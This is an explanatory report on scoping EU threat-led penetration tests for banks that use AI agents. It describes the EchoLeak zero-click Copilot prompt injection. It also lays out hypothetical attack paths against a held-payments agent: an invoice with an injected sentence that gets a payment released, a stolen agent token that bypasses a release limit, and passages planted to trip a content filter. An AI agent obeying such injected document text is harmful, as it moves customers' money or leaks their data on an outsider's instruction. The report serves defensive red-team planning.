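Microsoft learnt of the flaw in January 2025 and finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711, describes an "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The copy in the GCVE (2025) vulnerability database shows that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores differ partly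 because Microsoft treated the damage as reaching beyond the component that contains the flaw. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not need to do anything.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind on a major AI product to need no action by the victim. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considers it less novel, calling it an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar attack on Copilot itself, which also began with an email but needed the victim to click on a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

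Ravia also writes that, as far as the team knows, no setting could have prevented the attack. Even if that is true, a company could still have limited the loss. Microsoft (2025) explains that customers can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, which presumably would have protected those files from EchoLeak too. Microsoft adds that it does not rely on blocking every injection, and its guidance for developers advises them to assume that such attacks are inevitable and design systems to contain them.

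More information disclosure flaws followed in 2026. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* records another command injection in Copilot, which the company has fixed on its own servers. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* also requires no customer action. Both notices are brief, and customers would struggle to tell from them whether the flaws could be exploited through retrieved content.

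### Testing only the mail server and the database host

Suppose a bank uses an assistant with a flaw like EchoLeak, and the bank's scope document lists the mail server and the host of the document database but not the retrieval pipeline between them. On the mail server, testers would try to take over mailboxes, forge senders and get malware past the scanner. An attacker exploiting the flaw would need none of these techniques, because the hostile email is a valid message to a valid address and the server delivers it correctly.

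Testers would check the database host for missing patches, weak passwords and accounts with too much read access. The assistant's search comes from an approved service on behalf of an employee who is allowed to read the documents, so the host correctly returns them. The data then leaves through the assistant's answer, which neither server produces, so both servers could pass every test while the bank kept losing documents.

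To find the flaw, testers have to trace the email from the mailbox into the model's input, where it sits beside the internal documents. The blue team needs to trace the same route afterwards, which is possible only if the pipeline records which passages it supplied for each answer. Without that record, the blue team might learn that a file had leaked but could not connect the leak to an email that arrived three weeks earlier.

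Host-level tests are still useful for the middle of the pipeline. They can show that the ingestion software's service identity has too many permissions, or that an administrator's stolen password gives write access to the index. The testers then need to show which decision a changed passage would affect.

### When write access is already a breach

A security manager might object that an attacker who can edit the procedure manual has already broken in. On this view, the bank should protect the manual and need not test what the agent does with a forged page.

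This objection is mostly right for a repository with a few named editors and an approval step. The bank should test those controls first, and testers would need a break-in or a leg-up to plant anything. But a planted entry can do more damage than the objection implies. Some clerks reading the manual would remember the old limit and question a new one, whereas an agent applies the new limit to every case as soon as the index refreshes. Many banks also keep procedures on internal websites that hundreds of employees can edit, because a wrong entry used to lead to nothing worse than a phone call. If the agent now reads the same website, any of those employees can change how it handles payments, although nobody decided to give them that power.

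The objection fails for repositories that accept material from outsiders by design. For example, closed case files contain customers' emails, and loan files contain documents that applicants wrote. Sending these doesn't require a breach, so testers can plant a false passage without access to the bank's systems.

Web pages are even more exposed. An agent that researches a new business customer may read the company's own website, where the company can publish whatever it wants the bank to believe. Independent sites offer limited protection. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents.

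Documents also move between repositories. For example, a clerk saves a customer's attachment to a shared drive, the pipeline indexes the drive, and months later it retrieves the attachment as an internal document. If the bank trusts repositories based only on who can save files there, it will treat that attachment as its own. The pipeline would have to record each document's original source and include it with every passage, so that both the agent and any later check can distinguish a customer's claim from the bank's rule.

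## Building the list from critical function to named AI components

A control team can ask for an attack on the procedure manual, the vector index or the agent's token only if it knows that they exist and affect payments. The TLPT regulation and the ECB's templates don't explain how to get from a function as broad as "interbank payments" to a list of such specific components. One workable method is to trace the route of a payment the bank has already handled. This will reveal any software that helped decide what happened to the payment, even if nobody entered it in an inventory.

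### Following one payment

The hypothetical bank with the enquiries desk also deals with payments that its fraud screening holds or that customers later dispute. Its draft scope document lists four systems for this work. The payment engine executes transfers, the fraud-screening platform checks them, and staff and software handle each held or disputed payment in the case management system. The identity provider signs people and programs in to the other three systems.

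The control team picks a closed case. A bakery bought an oven and sent €18,000 to a company it had never paid before. The payment scored 0.71 for fraud. The bank holds transfers that score above 0.6 and rejects those above 0.9, so it held this one and asked the bakery to explain. The owner replied and attached the invoice. An agent compared the invoice with the payment and looked up the release policy, which allowed it to release a payment below €20,000 to a new payee if the invoice matched. The agent then released the money. Nine days later the owner wrote that the oven had not arrived and asked for a refund. The agent classed the payment as one the customer had authorised, looked up the refund rule for such payments and recommended refusing the refund, and an employee agreed.

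A single case shows only one payment's route, so the team should add a payment that an employee released, one that the bank rejected, a successful refund claim, and a case from the busiest day of the month, when a fallback model is most likely to be used. Closed cases suit this stage better than new test payments because a control team member with ordinary access can read them without alerting anyone. If the logs don't show which model produced the output or which passages it received, the team has to work that out from the configuration.

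An architecture diagram is quicker to read than five case histories, but it shows what the developers intended when they drew it. Still, the control team has limited time. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) allows 24 weeks for preparation, with each member other than the lead expected to spend two to four hours a week on it. That is 48 to 96 hours each, and the team must also hire the testers and assess the risks in that time, so it can't trace five cases through every part of ten functions. It should start with the functions it expects to include in the test, and within those with the work where it knows software makes or prepares decisions.

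### Where a model's output changes the result

At each step, the team asks what would have happened to the money if the software had produced the worst plausible output. With a fraud score of 0.55, the payment would have gone out without questions. If the language model accepted a forged invoice as a match, the bank would release a fraudulent payment. The label "authorised by the customer" determined which refund rule applied, and the on-screen recommendation probably influenced the employee.

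Two other outputs are easy to overlook because no customer or clerk reads them. An embedding model helps determine which passage the search for the release policy returns, and a different passage could have given a different limit. The language model's provider also runs a content filter on text before it reaches the model. If the filter blocked the owner's reply as suspicious, a legitimate payment would stay on hold.

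Some outputs don't affect the payment. The language model also edits the wording of the message that asks the customer to explain, but the link and account details come from a fixed template. Another model forecasts how many cases will arrive next week so that the bank can plan its rota. A bad forecast would slow the work by a few hours, so the team can leave this model out unless a delay that long would materially harm the function.

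The answers also provide the justification the ECB wants for each system. A sentence such as "the agent's reading of the invoice decides whether a held payment below €20,000 goes out" is enough, and a board member can follow it.

### Following data and permissions outward

The team then works backwards and forwards from each of these points. When the agent released the bakery's payment, it had read the owner's reply, the invoice, a policy passage and a note about the payee. The reply and the invoice came from a customer. The policy passage came from a vector index, which an ingestion job fills every night from the policy repository and closed cases. The team finds that 140 employees can edit the repository. The note came from the agent's memory, which all held-payment cases share.

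Downstream, the agent called a payment-release connector under its own service identity. The connector refused any release above €20,000, but the payment engine would accept any amount from that identity. Anyone who stole the agent's token could therefore bypass the limit by sending an order straight to the engine. A diagram that showed only an arrow between "agent" and "payment engine" would have hidden this weakness.

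The team also asks who can change each component without a new release of the surrounding system. The bank's data scientists retrain the fraud model every month while the screening platform stays the same. The provider can replace the language model, and any of the 140 editors can change the release policy at any time.

Every source has sources of its own, so the team needs to decide where to stop tracing. The policy repository, for example, depends on its editors' laptops, which depend on the office network. The team can stop when it reaches a system already on the list, or one that matters only as a way in. A laptop doesn't need a row, because testers can use it to reach the repository even if it isn't listed.

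A checklist can reveal components that the tracing missed. *AI pentest scoping playbook*, by Devansh, divides an AI system into the model, its data pipelines, its integration with applications, autonomous agents and the underlying infrastructure. If the team has found nothing in one of these layers, it should look again. The guide, which gives a security practitioner's personal views, also contains more than 80 questions, such as who controls document ingestion and who can deploy a new version of the model. It concerns ordinary penetration tests, where a client can put all of these questions to its developers, whereas a control team has to answer most of them from records.

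### Asset records

Article 8 of DORA requires a bank to identify all its information and ICT assets, and to map those it considers critical and how they depend on one another. The bank must review this documentation at least once a year and update its inventories after every major change. DORA defines an ICT asset as software or hardware "in the network and information systems used by the financial entity", and an information asset as a collection of information worth protecting. The agent is clearly an ICT asset, the release policy is clearly an information asset, and the vector index is probably both.

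It is less clear whether a hosted model belongs on the list. An asset counts if it is in systems the bank uses, even if the bank doesn't own it, but one could argue that a model on a provider's computers lies outside those systems. The bank would gain little from this argument, because Article 8 separately requires it to document every process that depends on an outside ICT provider.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) lists what the bank must record about each ICT asset: its identifier, location, classification, owner, the business functions it supports, its recovery requirements, whether external networks can reach it, its links to other assets, and the date when the supplier's support ends. If the bank records the functions and links properly, a single search for "payments" should return the agent and the index. The bank can enter a model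 version's retirement date as the end of support, which would warn the team if the version is due to change during the test.

The field on external networks can mislead. The correct answer for the vector index is "no", because no outside computer can connect to its server, but the bakery's invoice may still end up in the index once its case closes. The control team therefore needs to know where an asset's contents come from, which the required fields do not cover.

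Article 10 of the same regulation offers a shortcut. It requires the bank to track the third-party software libraries, including open-source ones, behind services that support critical or important functions, and to monitor their versions. Model providers publish libraries that make their models easier to call. If the bank's records list one of these libraries for the case management software, the software calls that provider's models, or did at some point. A control team member can search the records without asking the developers.

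Even a careful bank's asset records will still have gaps. The bank must update them after a major change, but a vendor's new AI feature can go unrecorded if staff treat it as a routine update.

On 31 July 2026 the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, published the statement *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*. The ESAs say that prevention relies on "comprehensive and continuously updated inventories of all IT assets", including data repositories, programming interfaces and "AI/ML components". They add that the bank can then classify assets by criticality and exposure.

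The ESAs' statement is the most direct support in the EU texts for listing AI components, but it is a weak legal basis. The ESAs only "encourage" banks to act, and the statement is about attackers who use AI. The phrase "AI/ML components" appears in the body of the statement. The annex, which the ESAs describe as illustrative and adding no requirements, includes inventory management only as an example of basic hygiene. There the ESAs also suggest that banks identify their dependence on open-source libraries and external APIs, and that resilience tests simulate AI-enhanced attacks. None of this concerns the scope document. The statement is more useful to a control team indirectly, because a bank that follows it will have AI components in the inventory from which scoping usually starts.

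### Contracts, model inventories and bills of materials

DORA also requires banks to keep a register of every contract for ICT services from outside providers, at both bank and group level (A&O Shearman, *Implementing Regulation on Standard Templates for the Register of Information*). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) contains the register's templates, which identify each provider by a company code, such as the international Legal Entity Identifier (European Commission, *Corrigendum to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956*, 2025).

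The control team should therefore search for companies rather than products. The register may list a chatbot's maker but not the chatbot itself. If the bank buys access to a model through its cloud provider, the contract will name the cloud provider and perhaps no other company. Searching by type of service is also unreliable. CMS's *EU’s final ITS version extends the scope of ICT services* lists types that include software development, data provision and data analysis, and two employees could reasonably classify the same hosted model under different types. Where the register records a vendor's subcontractors, the team should read those entries too, because they may show a model inside a purchased product.

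Many banks also keep an inventory of models for model risk management, the work of checking that their models are sound. This inventory very likely includes the fraud-scoring model, with its owner and last validation date. It is less likely to include the language model, particularly at a bank that follows the US guidance, which excludes generative and agentic AI, as Guda and colleagues noted. Because these inventories are organised by model, even a complete one may have no place for the release connector or the agent's token.

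A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components inside a program. The two most widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). The paper adds that existing standards do not capture the full complexity of AI systems, because datasets and models raise further questions about origin and compliance.

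Researchers have responded with AI bills of materials. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes several that are not yet formal standards. One covers a model's name, version, dependencies, architecture and data origins, as well as ethical and environmental matters and limits on its use. Another, the Decision Bill of Materials, is meant to make individual decisions traceable, which is closer to what a control team wants to know.

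*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX with fields for the training data and a checksum of the model file. The extension is designed for secure research environments, but the checksum field would also suit a bank's fraud model.

What an AI bill of materials can show depends on the information used to build it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used an OWASP tool that builds a CycloneDX file from a model's public Hugging Face page. The tool records the model as a component, along with its description, licence, configuration details and external references. The file describes the model as its publisher released it, so it can't show that the bank fine-tuned the model on closed cases or that an agent uses it to release payments. A bill of materials can therefore supply the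 version and origin of a component the team has already found. It can also reveal a model inside a purchased product if the vendor supplies a bill of materials for the whole product.

### Checking the records without revealing the test

The bank's cloud bills and network logs show what its software did, so they can reveal a component missing from the official records. Providers often charge for hosted models by the amount of text processed, so a charge like this in the payments department's budget shows that somebody there uses a model. In a year of bills, the hypothetical bank's control team finds small charges for an older language model on the last two days of most months. The model turns out to be the fallback for busy periods. Four of the five closed cases never used it, and the log of the fifth gave only the provider's general product name.

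The bill for a fixed annual licence doesn't show how much each department uses, and a model on the bank's own servers may appear on bills only as hardware. Network logs can show connections to a model provider, but if all departments connect through the central AI platform, the logs will show only the platform. The team then needs the platform's own records of which application made each request. Neither the logs nor these records cover a purchased product that runs on the vendor's computers, because its requests to the model never cross the bank's network.

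Requesting logs can also reveal the test. A request for "all connections from the held-payments agent since March" would disclose a good deal even without the word "test". The European Commission counts security monitoring, infrastructure services and the helpdesk as blue team tasks, so the people who hold the logs are often those who must not learn of the test. The control team has to consult the test managers before it involves any of them. The ECB warns that the bank may not receive its attestation if the control team inappropriately discloses details to the blue team.

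The easiest way round this is to build the list before the authority notifies the bank of a TLPT, when there is no test to conceal. A bank can trace its payments and list its AI components as part of its yearly review under Article 8, with help from the platform team, the developers and the security staff. When the notification arrives, the control team only has to select from the list and update it. Significant banks have a genuine reason to do this work now, because the ECB has requested a plan of action on AI-enabled threats.

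A control team that starts without such a list has fewer options, but they are probably sufficient:

- It can choose members who already have access to the records. The ECB recommends experts with the broadest range of knowledge, so that the team stays small. Someone who can open the asset inventory, the contract register and the AI platform's settings is worth more here than three specialists.
- It can take complete exports. A request for the whole contract register reveals less than a request for the contracts behind held payments.
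- It can use questions that the bank asks anyway. If the annual supplier questionnaire asks every vendor whether its products contain a model that another company hosts, the case management vendor's answer gives nothing away.
- It can bring in an expert for a limited purpose. The ECB accepts occasional helpers who know about the process and the need for secrecy, and suggests that they may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. For an outside provider, it advises an early, confidential conversation with a trusted contact.

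Inventing an audit as a cover story is risky because the head of the platform team may well call the audit department to ask about it.

Once the team has the records, it compares them with its tracing to find components that appear in only one of the two. If a component on the payment's route has no asset record, the inventory has a gap that the bank will have to fix, though a sudden correction to one entry during a covert test could attract attention. A component that the records link to payments but that none of the five cases used may belong to a branch the team hasn't traced, or it may be obsolete. At the hypothetical bank, the supplier questionnaire shows that the case management product can summarise cases with an outside company's model, but the settings confirm that the bank has this feature switched off.

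### Which components get their own row

Tracing usually turns up far more components than a scope document can hold. The EU texts contain no rule for choosing among them, so the following working rule is a proposal made here, without any official standing. List an AI component separately if its compromise could change the function's outcome while every host already on the list stays intact, and if at least one of these statements is also true:

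- it takes input that outsiders can influence;
- it holds its own authority, such as a token or a permission;
- it can change without a release of its parent system.

Then merge components that share an owner, an access path and a flag.

The condition about hosts exists because testers already know how to attack a listed server. If an attacker could alter a component only by taking over its server, the server's existing row already gives testers a reason to attack it. If the attacker has another route, such as submitting an invoice or editing a policy page, testers could take over every listed server and never try that route. A component qualifies if it has at least one such route. The vector index qualifies because a planted document can change its contents, even though an attacker could also break into the database.

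The other three statements filter out components that probably don't need separate attention. Suppose the bank uses a small model to estimate how much an insured item has lost in value. The model works only from internal tables, has no permissions and changes only when the whole application does. An insider might tamper with it, but it can stay within the application's row, where it remains in scope. The model behind the staff rota is excluded earlier, because its failure would not affect payments.

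The merging step combines components that have the same owner, access path and objective, because with separate rows the testers would follow the same route to the same objective twice. An access path is the means by which an attacker reaches a component, such as a customer's email or an administrator's account. Components with the same owner usually need the same person to consent to testing and make repairs.

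Awkwardly, many conventional components would also pass the rule. The list of sanctioned people and companies, for example, changes daily without any software release, and a missing name could let a forbidden payment through while every server works correctly. This seems to be a reason to give the sanctions list its own row rather than to leave out the AI components. Still, a bank that applied the rule to all its software would need a longer document.

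The team also has to judge what counts as "could", since almost any component could change an outcome through a long enough chain of events. The traced payments help limit the list. If the team can't point to a step in a real case where a component's output or permission mattered, it should have a good reason for including that component.

### Twelve rows for held and disputed payments

For the hypothetical bank, the rule adds eight rows to the original four. The team tests every new component against the four original hosts.

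| Supporting system | Part it plays | Owner | Outside provider | Reason for its own row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment engine | Holds, sends or returns the money | Payments IT | None | Already listed |
| Fraud-screening platform | Applies the limits of 0.6 and 0.9 | Fraud department | Software vendor | Already listed |
| Case management system | Stores messages, invoices and decisions | Payment operations | Software vendor | Already listed |
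| Identity provider | Signs in staff and software | Security department | Cloud provider | Already listed |
| Fraud-scoring model | Produces the score | Data science team | None | Payers influence its input, and it changes every month |
| Hosted language model with content filter | Judges replies and invoices, classifies disputes | AI platform team | Model provider | Reads customers' text, and the provider can change it |
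| Agent orchestration with memory | Assembles the model's input, calls tools, keeps notes on payees | AI platform team | None | Takes in customers' text, and its notes change with every case |
| Payment-release connector | Passes on release orders and enforces the limit of €20,000 | Payments IT | None | An administrator can change the limit without a release |
| Agent service identity | Authorises the release | AI platform team | None | Can release a held payment of any amount |
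| Policy repository | Holds the release and refund rules | Payments policy team | None | 140 employees can change it without a release |
| Ingestion job | Copies policies and closed cases into the index | AI platform team | None | Reads customers' files and has access to several departments' documents |
| Vector index with embedding model and access filter | Selects the passages that the model reads | AI platform team | None | Contains text from customers and changes every night |

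To meet Annex II, the bank would also record the jurisdictions in which it uses each system and a preliminary flag for each.

Several of these decisions were judgement calls. The content filter shares a row with the language model because the same provider runs both and a single request passes through them. The older fallback model is in that row too, since the bank reaches it through the same provider and connection. If the fallback model came from a second provider, it would need its own row, because another company would have to agree to the test.

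The agent's identity and its orchestration layer have the same owner, but an attacker reaches them differently. Text in an invoice can influence the orchestration layer, while a stolen token lets the attacker use the identity without involving the agent. The connector is listed separately from the identity because the payments department runs the connector and the identity can bypass the connector's limit.

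The last row combines the embedding model, the index and the access filter because they have one owner here and the testers could pursue the same objective in all three. They would try to get a passage that doesn't belong, such as a false policy or another customer's file, into a case. The team would have to separate the components at a bank where the legal department manages the access filter or an outside company provides the embedding model.

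The policy repository contains no AI, but it has a row because the agent now applies the rules in it. Its owners may not know how important that makes it.

The new list also changes who has to be involved. The original four rows had four owners, while the full twelve have seven. One of them is the AI platform team, which owns five of the new rows and which nobody had consulted. The list also includes the model provider, and the bank's contract may not allow testers to attack the provider's service.

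### When finer division stops helping

The control team could divide the list further. The orchestration layer contains a template for the model's instructions, a component that selects tools, a retry mechanism and a memory store, and the policy repository has several hundred pages. But each additional row needs its own flag and leaves less time for the others. If the testers attacked the systems one after another in the minimum twelve-week test, they would have an average of one week for each of the twelve, but only about two days each if there were 40.

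A component is worth listing in its own row if doing so changes how testers would attack, whose consent they need, what counts as success or who would repair the weakness. The agent's memory, for example, shares a row with the orchestration layer because the platform team owns both, customers' text reaches both, and the objective for both is a payment to the wrong account. If the enquiries desk began to use the same memory, a note from one desk could influence a payment at the other. Testers could then plant text in one place and look for the result elsewhere. That would be a different attack with a different objective, so the memory would need its own row.

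Very narrow rows can shrink the scope, because testers need permission to attack anything outside it. If the document lists the instruction template and the tool selector but omits the retry mechanism, a careful tester might conclude that the retry mechanism is off limits. A row for "agent orchestration, including memory and all tool-calling software" avoids the problem. Broad wording is safe as long as it mentions the parts most likely to be forgotten.

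Shared components also lengthen the list. If the components in the eight new rows support four subfunctions, and the bank repeats them under each one as in the ECB's template, they take up 32 rows. The bank can choose its own format, so it could describe the platform once and list the subfunctions that use each component beside it. It would still need to consider the flags separately for each subfunction, because the same false passage might release a payment in one and only delay an answer in another.

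Some institutions will need fewer rows than the hypothetical bank. A payment institution might buy its whole dispute service from one vendor and have no access to the model, the index or the permissions. Those parts would share an owner and perhaps an access path, so a single row that names them could be enough. If they were split into separate rows, the institution couldn't verify the list and the testers couldn't use it without the vendor's help.

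Devansh recommends a scope document of 10 to 20 pages for an ordinary AI penetration test, with the owner, version and environment of every testable component. A TLPT scope document also covers the bank's other systems, needs board approval, and would help a real attacker if it leaked. It can therefore name each component by its role, while the control team keeps the details in a working file and later shares them with the testers.

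This arrangement also handles change better. The fraud-scoring model changes every month, so the version in use when the board approves the scope will have been replaced by the time testing starts, but the description "fraud-scoring model for transfers" will still be correct. Shortly before the testers finish their plan, the control team can trace one recent payment again and compare its route with the list. If the bank has connected the agent to a new tool, the team can add that tool to the plan before the authority approves the plan.

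## Turning listed components into flags and attack scenarios

Each of the hypothetical bank's twelve rows for held and disputed payments needs at least one flag. Testers know when they have taken over a server, but a successful attack on a language model is harder to recognize, because the model may answer the same email differently an hour later and makes some mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. The control team therefore has to decide beforehand which result will count as a successful attack.

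### An effect on the payment

The ECB wants the control team to state "what has to happen for the flag to be considered to be reached", and DNB asks which testing activity would demonstrate the compromise. A flag such as "make the chatbot misbehave" meets neither requirement. Testers could claim success after getting the bank's assistant to write an offensive poem, and the bank would learn nothing about its payments. *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems*, a guide from the security company LevelBlue, calls this "stunt-based testing" and warns that it often leaves engineers without a clear way to fix anything.

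A useful flag describes a change in a system that keeps exact records. For the held-payments agent, the flag could be that the payment engine releases a marked test payment that the release policy should have kept on hold. A marked test payment moves money between accounts the bank controls and carries a reference that identifies it to the control team. The engine records whether it released the payment, so nobody has to interpret the model's text.

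A flag's wording should leave the method open. If the flag says "use prompt injection to release a payment", testers who find the agent's token in a shared folder can't claim it, even though a real attacker could use the token. The control team also has to say how many successes it requires. One is enough for a wrongly released payment, because the money is already gone. The testers should still report how many times they tried, since a success on the second attempt may need a different fix from one on the fortieth.

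DNB also calls flags "crown jewels". The term suits a customer database, but it could lead a control team to look only for valuable things to steal and overlook the decision to release a payment, which is just as valuable to a fraudster.

### Three flags for held and disputed payments

The scope document needs only a high-level description of each preliminary flag, so the details below could wait for the red team test plan.

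| Harm | Listed component | Result that counts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Vector index with embedding model and access filter | A tester posing as one customer receives a random code that exists only in another test customer's closed case | The agent's reply and the log of retrieved passages |
| Integrity | Agent orchestration with memory | The agent releases a marked €18,000 payment although the invoice comes from a company other than the payee, and no employee takes part | The payment engine's record and the case history |
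| Availability | Hosted language model with content filter | At least five of ten marked payments stay on hold past the next-day deadline although the payer has answered every question | Times recorded in the case management system |

The confidentiality flag uses a random twelve-character code because language models sometimes invent plausible details. If the agent replied with an account number, the testers would have to work out whether it had leaked the number or made it up, but it couldn't plausibly guess the code.

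For the availability flag, the testers could exploit the provider's content filter, which also scans retrieved passages. They would send a document containing text that the filter always blocks, and wait for the bank to close the case and index the document. Any later case that retrieves the passage would fail and join the queue for an employee. The testers would write the passage so that only the wording of their own test cases retrieves it.

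This flag needs a threshold because some payments are late anyway. If the bank normally misses its deadline for one held payment in twenty, a single late payment could be an ordinary delay. Five or more late payments out of ten would happen by chance about once in 15,700 trials if delays are independent. Real delays tend to cluster on busy days, so the testers should also send ten ordinary test payments on the same days and compare the two groups.

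### From an invoice to a marked payment

In one example of a complete attack path, for the integrity flag, the testers imitate criminals who have taken over a firm's online banking and want to send themselves €18,000. The control team gives the testers a test firm's account to start from and a second account to receive the money. The test plan must describe the prerequisites of each expected path and set deadlines for the leg-ups. The table divides this example into the three phases that the plan must schedule: in, through and out.

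| Phase | Step | What has to happen | Possible leg-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | The testers order the €18,000 transfer to a new payee | The fraud model scores it between 0.6 and 0.9, so the bank holds it | The control team suggests an amount and a time of day likely to produce such a score |
| In | They answer the bank's questions and attach another company's invoice, with a sentence saying that the payee collects this company's debts | The software extracts the sentence and includes it in the model's input | The control team says which file types the software can read |
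| Through | The agent compares the invoice with the payment and looks up the release policy | The model accepts the invoice as a match | The testers see the instructions that the bank gives the model |
| Through | The agent calls the payment-release connector | The connector accepts the order because the amount is below €20,000 | The testers receive the agent's token and send the order themselves |
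| Through | The payment engine sends the money | The marked payment arrives in the second account | None |
| Out | The testers stop and list every document they submitted | The control team can find the documents and any notes the agent made from them | None |

The testers deliberately use an invoice from the wrong company. If they forged one that matched the payment, a careful clerk would probably accept it too. The bank would learn that its release policy relies on documents anyone can forge, which is useful, but it would learn little about the agent. With a mismatched invoice, the bank's own rule requires a refusal, so if the agent releases the payment, either the added sentence misled the model or the model failed to compare the names. The testers can distinguish these explanations by sending the same invoice without the sentence.

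Leg-ups change what the testers can conclude. If they have to be given the token for the fourth step, they have shown only that the payment engine accepts instructions from anyone who holds it, not that they can mislead the agent with an invoice. Annex V requires their report to list the leg-ups they received and to separate successful paths from unsuccessful ones.

The blue team must respond to the same report step by step. Under Annex VI, it lists the attack actions it detected, with the matching log entries. It may have no entry for the second step, because attaching an invoice is normal customer activity. The bank would then know where it needs a new record.

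### How threat intelligence reaches the flags

The threat intelligence provider uses the scope document to decide who would want to reach the flags and how. The ECB illustrates this with a grid of attackers and functions, in which an organised criminal group targets payment processes to make fraudulent transfers. The provider has to support each pairing with evidence, and should normally outline at least six scenarios for the control team lead to choose from.

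The ECB tells providers to describe the attackers' methods using the latest version of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK divides behaviour into tactics (the attacker's immediate goals), techniques (ways of achieving them) and procedures (how a particular group or piece of malware did it). In one of the ECB's examples, the flag is to steal sensitive data, the tactic is exfiltration, the technique is automated exfiltration, and one procedure is the way the USBStealer malware copies collected files onto removable drives.

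MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. The September 2025 edition contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). New entries included poisoning an agent's memory, taking data from retrieval databases and sending data out through an agent's tools. In the invoice attack, "LLM Prompt Injection" covers the added sentence and "AI Agent Tool Invocation" covers the call to the connector. If the agent also stores in memory that the payee is a genuine debt collector, "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory" applies as well. ATT&CK covers the takeover of the firm's online banking, so the provider needs both catalogues to describe the whole attack path. The TLPT regulation names neither, so the provider may combine them.

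Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS now has monthly releases and that the project they describe added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Contributors include JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. Several releases will come out during a test that takes most of a year, so the intelligence report should record which one it used.

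The two catalogues are also starting to overlap. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces that version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, has "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in the part covering companies' systems. A provider who follows the ECB's instruction to use the latest version will therefore find AI techniques without opening ATLAS. The provider still has to check each one, because "AI-enabled" presumably refers to attackers' use of AI, which may have nothing to do with the bank's own models. An ATT&CK entry republished by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, is closer to the invoice attack. It says that some adversaries may hide prompt injections in emails or documents as invisible characters.

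Testers can also save time by looking for "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers rely. To look for these in its investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped the attack behaviour to ATLAS and drew the sequence of steps. For the hypothetical bank, all three flags depend on getting a customer's text into the model's input, so the testers could study once how the bank reads customers' documents and use what they learn for all three.

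### Attacks that no criminal has yet used

An intelligence provider might refuse to propose the invoice attack if it can't name a criminal group that has used a similar one against a bank. That would be reasonable, because the ECB (2025) describes intelligence-led tests as mimicking real attackers whom the intelligence identifies as a genuine threat. If any attack from a research paper qualified, testers would choose the ones they found interesting, and the bank could spend its twelve weeks on attacks that nobody intends to carry out.

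As an exception, Article 10(4) allows at most one of the selected scenarios to be "non-threat-led". That scenario may be based on a forward-looking and even fictitious threat if the threat has high predictive value. The ECB calls it "scenario X" and lets the testers settle its details during the attack. The invoice attack would fit, but a bank has only one such scenario, and after the supervisors' warnings of 2026 it may prefer to use it for an attacker who finds unknown software flaws with a very capable model.

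The other scenarios leave more room for new techniques than the objection implies. The ECB says providers should not rely only on historical data, and expects them to work out where an attacker will go next. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) allows testers to combine techniques from several attackers and to improvise with techniques missing from the plan. On this reading, a scenario may use a new technique as long as there is evidence for the attacker and the motive. For example, criminals who forge invoices to redirect payments are thoroughly documented, and they could easily add a sentence to the invoice for the bank's software to read.

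The same guidance supports a stricter reading, because it places techniques that "have not yet been seen but are expected in the future" under scenario X. A test manager could cite this to keep the invoice attack out of the ordinary scenarios. The EU texts don't settle which reading applies, so the control team should ask the test manager before the provider draws up its list.

ATLAS can make that conversation more precise. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded the evidence for each technique:

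- "feasible" means that it has worked in research;
- "demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system;
- "realized" means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

The case closest to the invoice attack appears to have been carried out only as a demonstration. Zenity Labs, a security research group, describes an ATLAS case study in which a user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a supplier's bank details and text injected by an outsider makes Copilot give fraudulent ones. The attacker didn't need a compromised account. Torkura (2025), in *AI Red Teaming*, says Zenity's researchers did this as an exercise in August 2024. Like EchoLeak, the attack arrived by email.

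IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test* describes another exercise that ended in a payment request. The attackers had taken over an executive's account and asked the assistant about recent financial activity, and it found a pending payment of $247,500. They then used the assistant to write to finance staff in the executive's style, asking them to change the destination account. They didn't have to trick the model, because it answered whoever was logged in. The exercise supports a scenario in which testers take over an employee's account and use the bank's assistant to find their target, but it is not evidence for attacks through documents.

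Criminals stole tokens from an AI product in the Salesloft Drift case, so a scenario that ends with the theft of the agent's token needs no exception. The invoice attack could be the last stage of a scenario about an established fraud group, if the test manager accepts the broader reading. Blocking payments through a planted passage has the weakest evidence of the three, so it would be the natural candidate for scenario X.

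A lack of known attacks on AI components is also weaker evidence that none have occurred than it would be for servers. A bank that keeps no record of what its agent read would probably file a successful invoice attack as ordinary fraud. The threat intelligence might therefore miss such attacks, though this doesn't show that they are happening.

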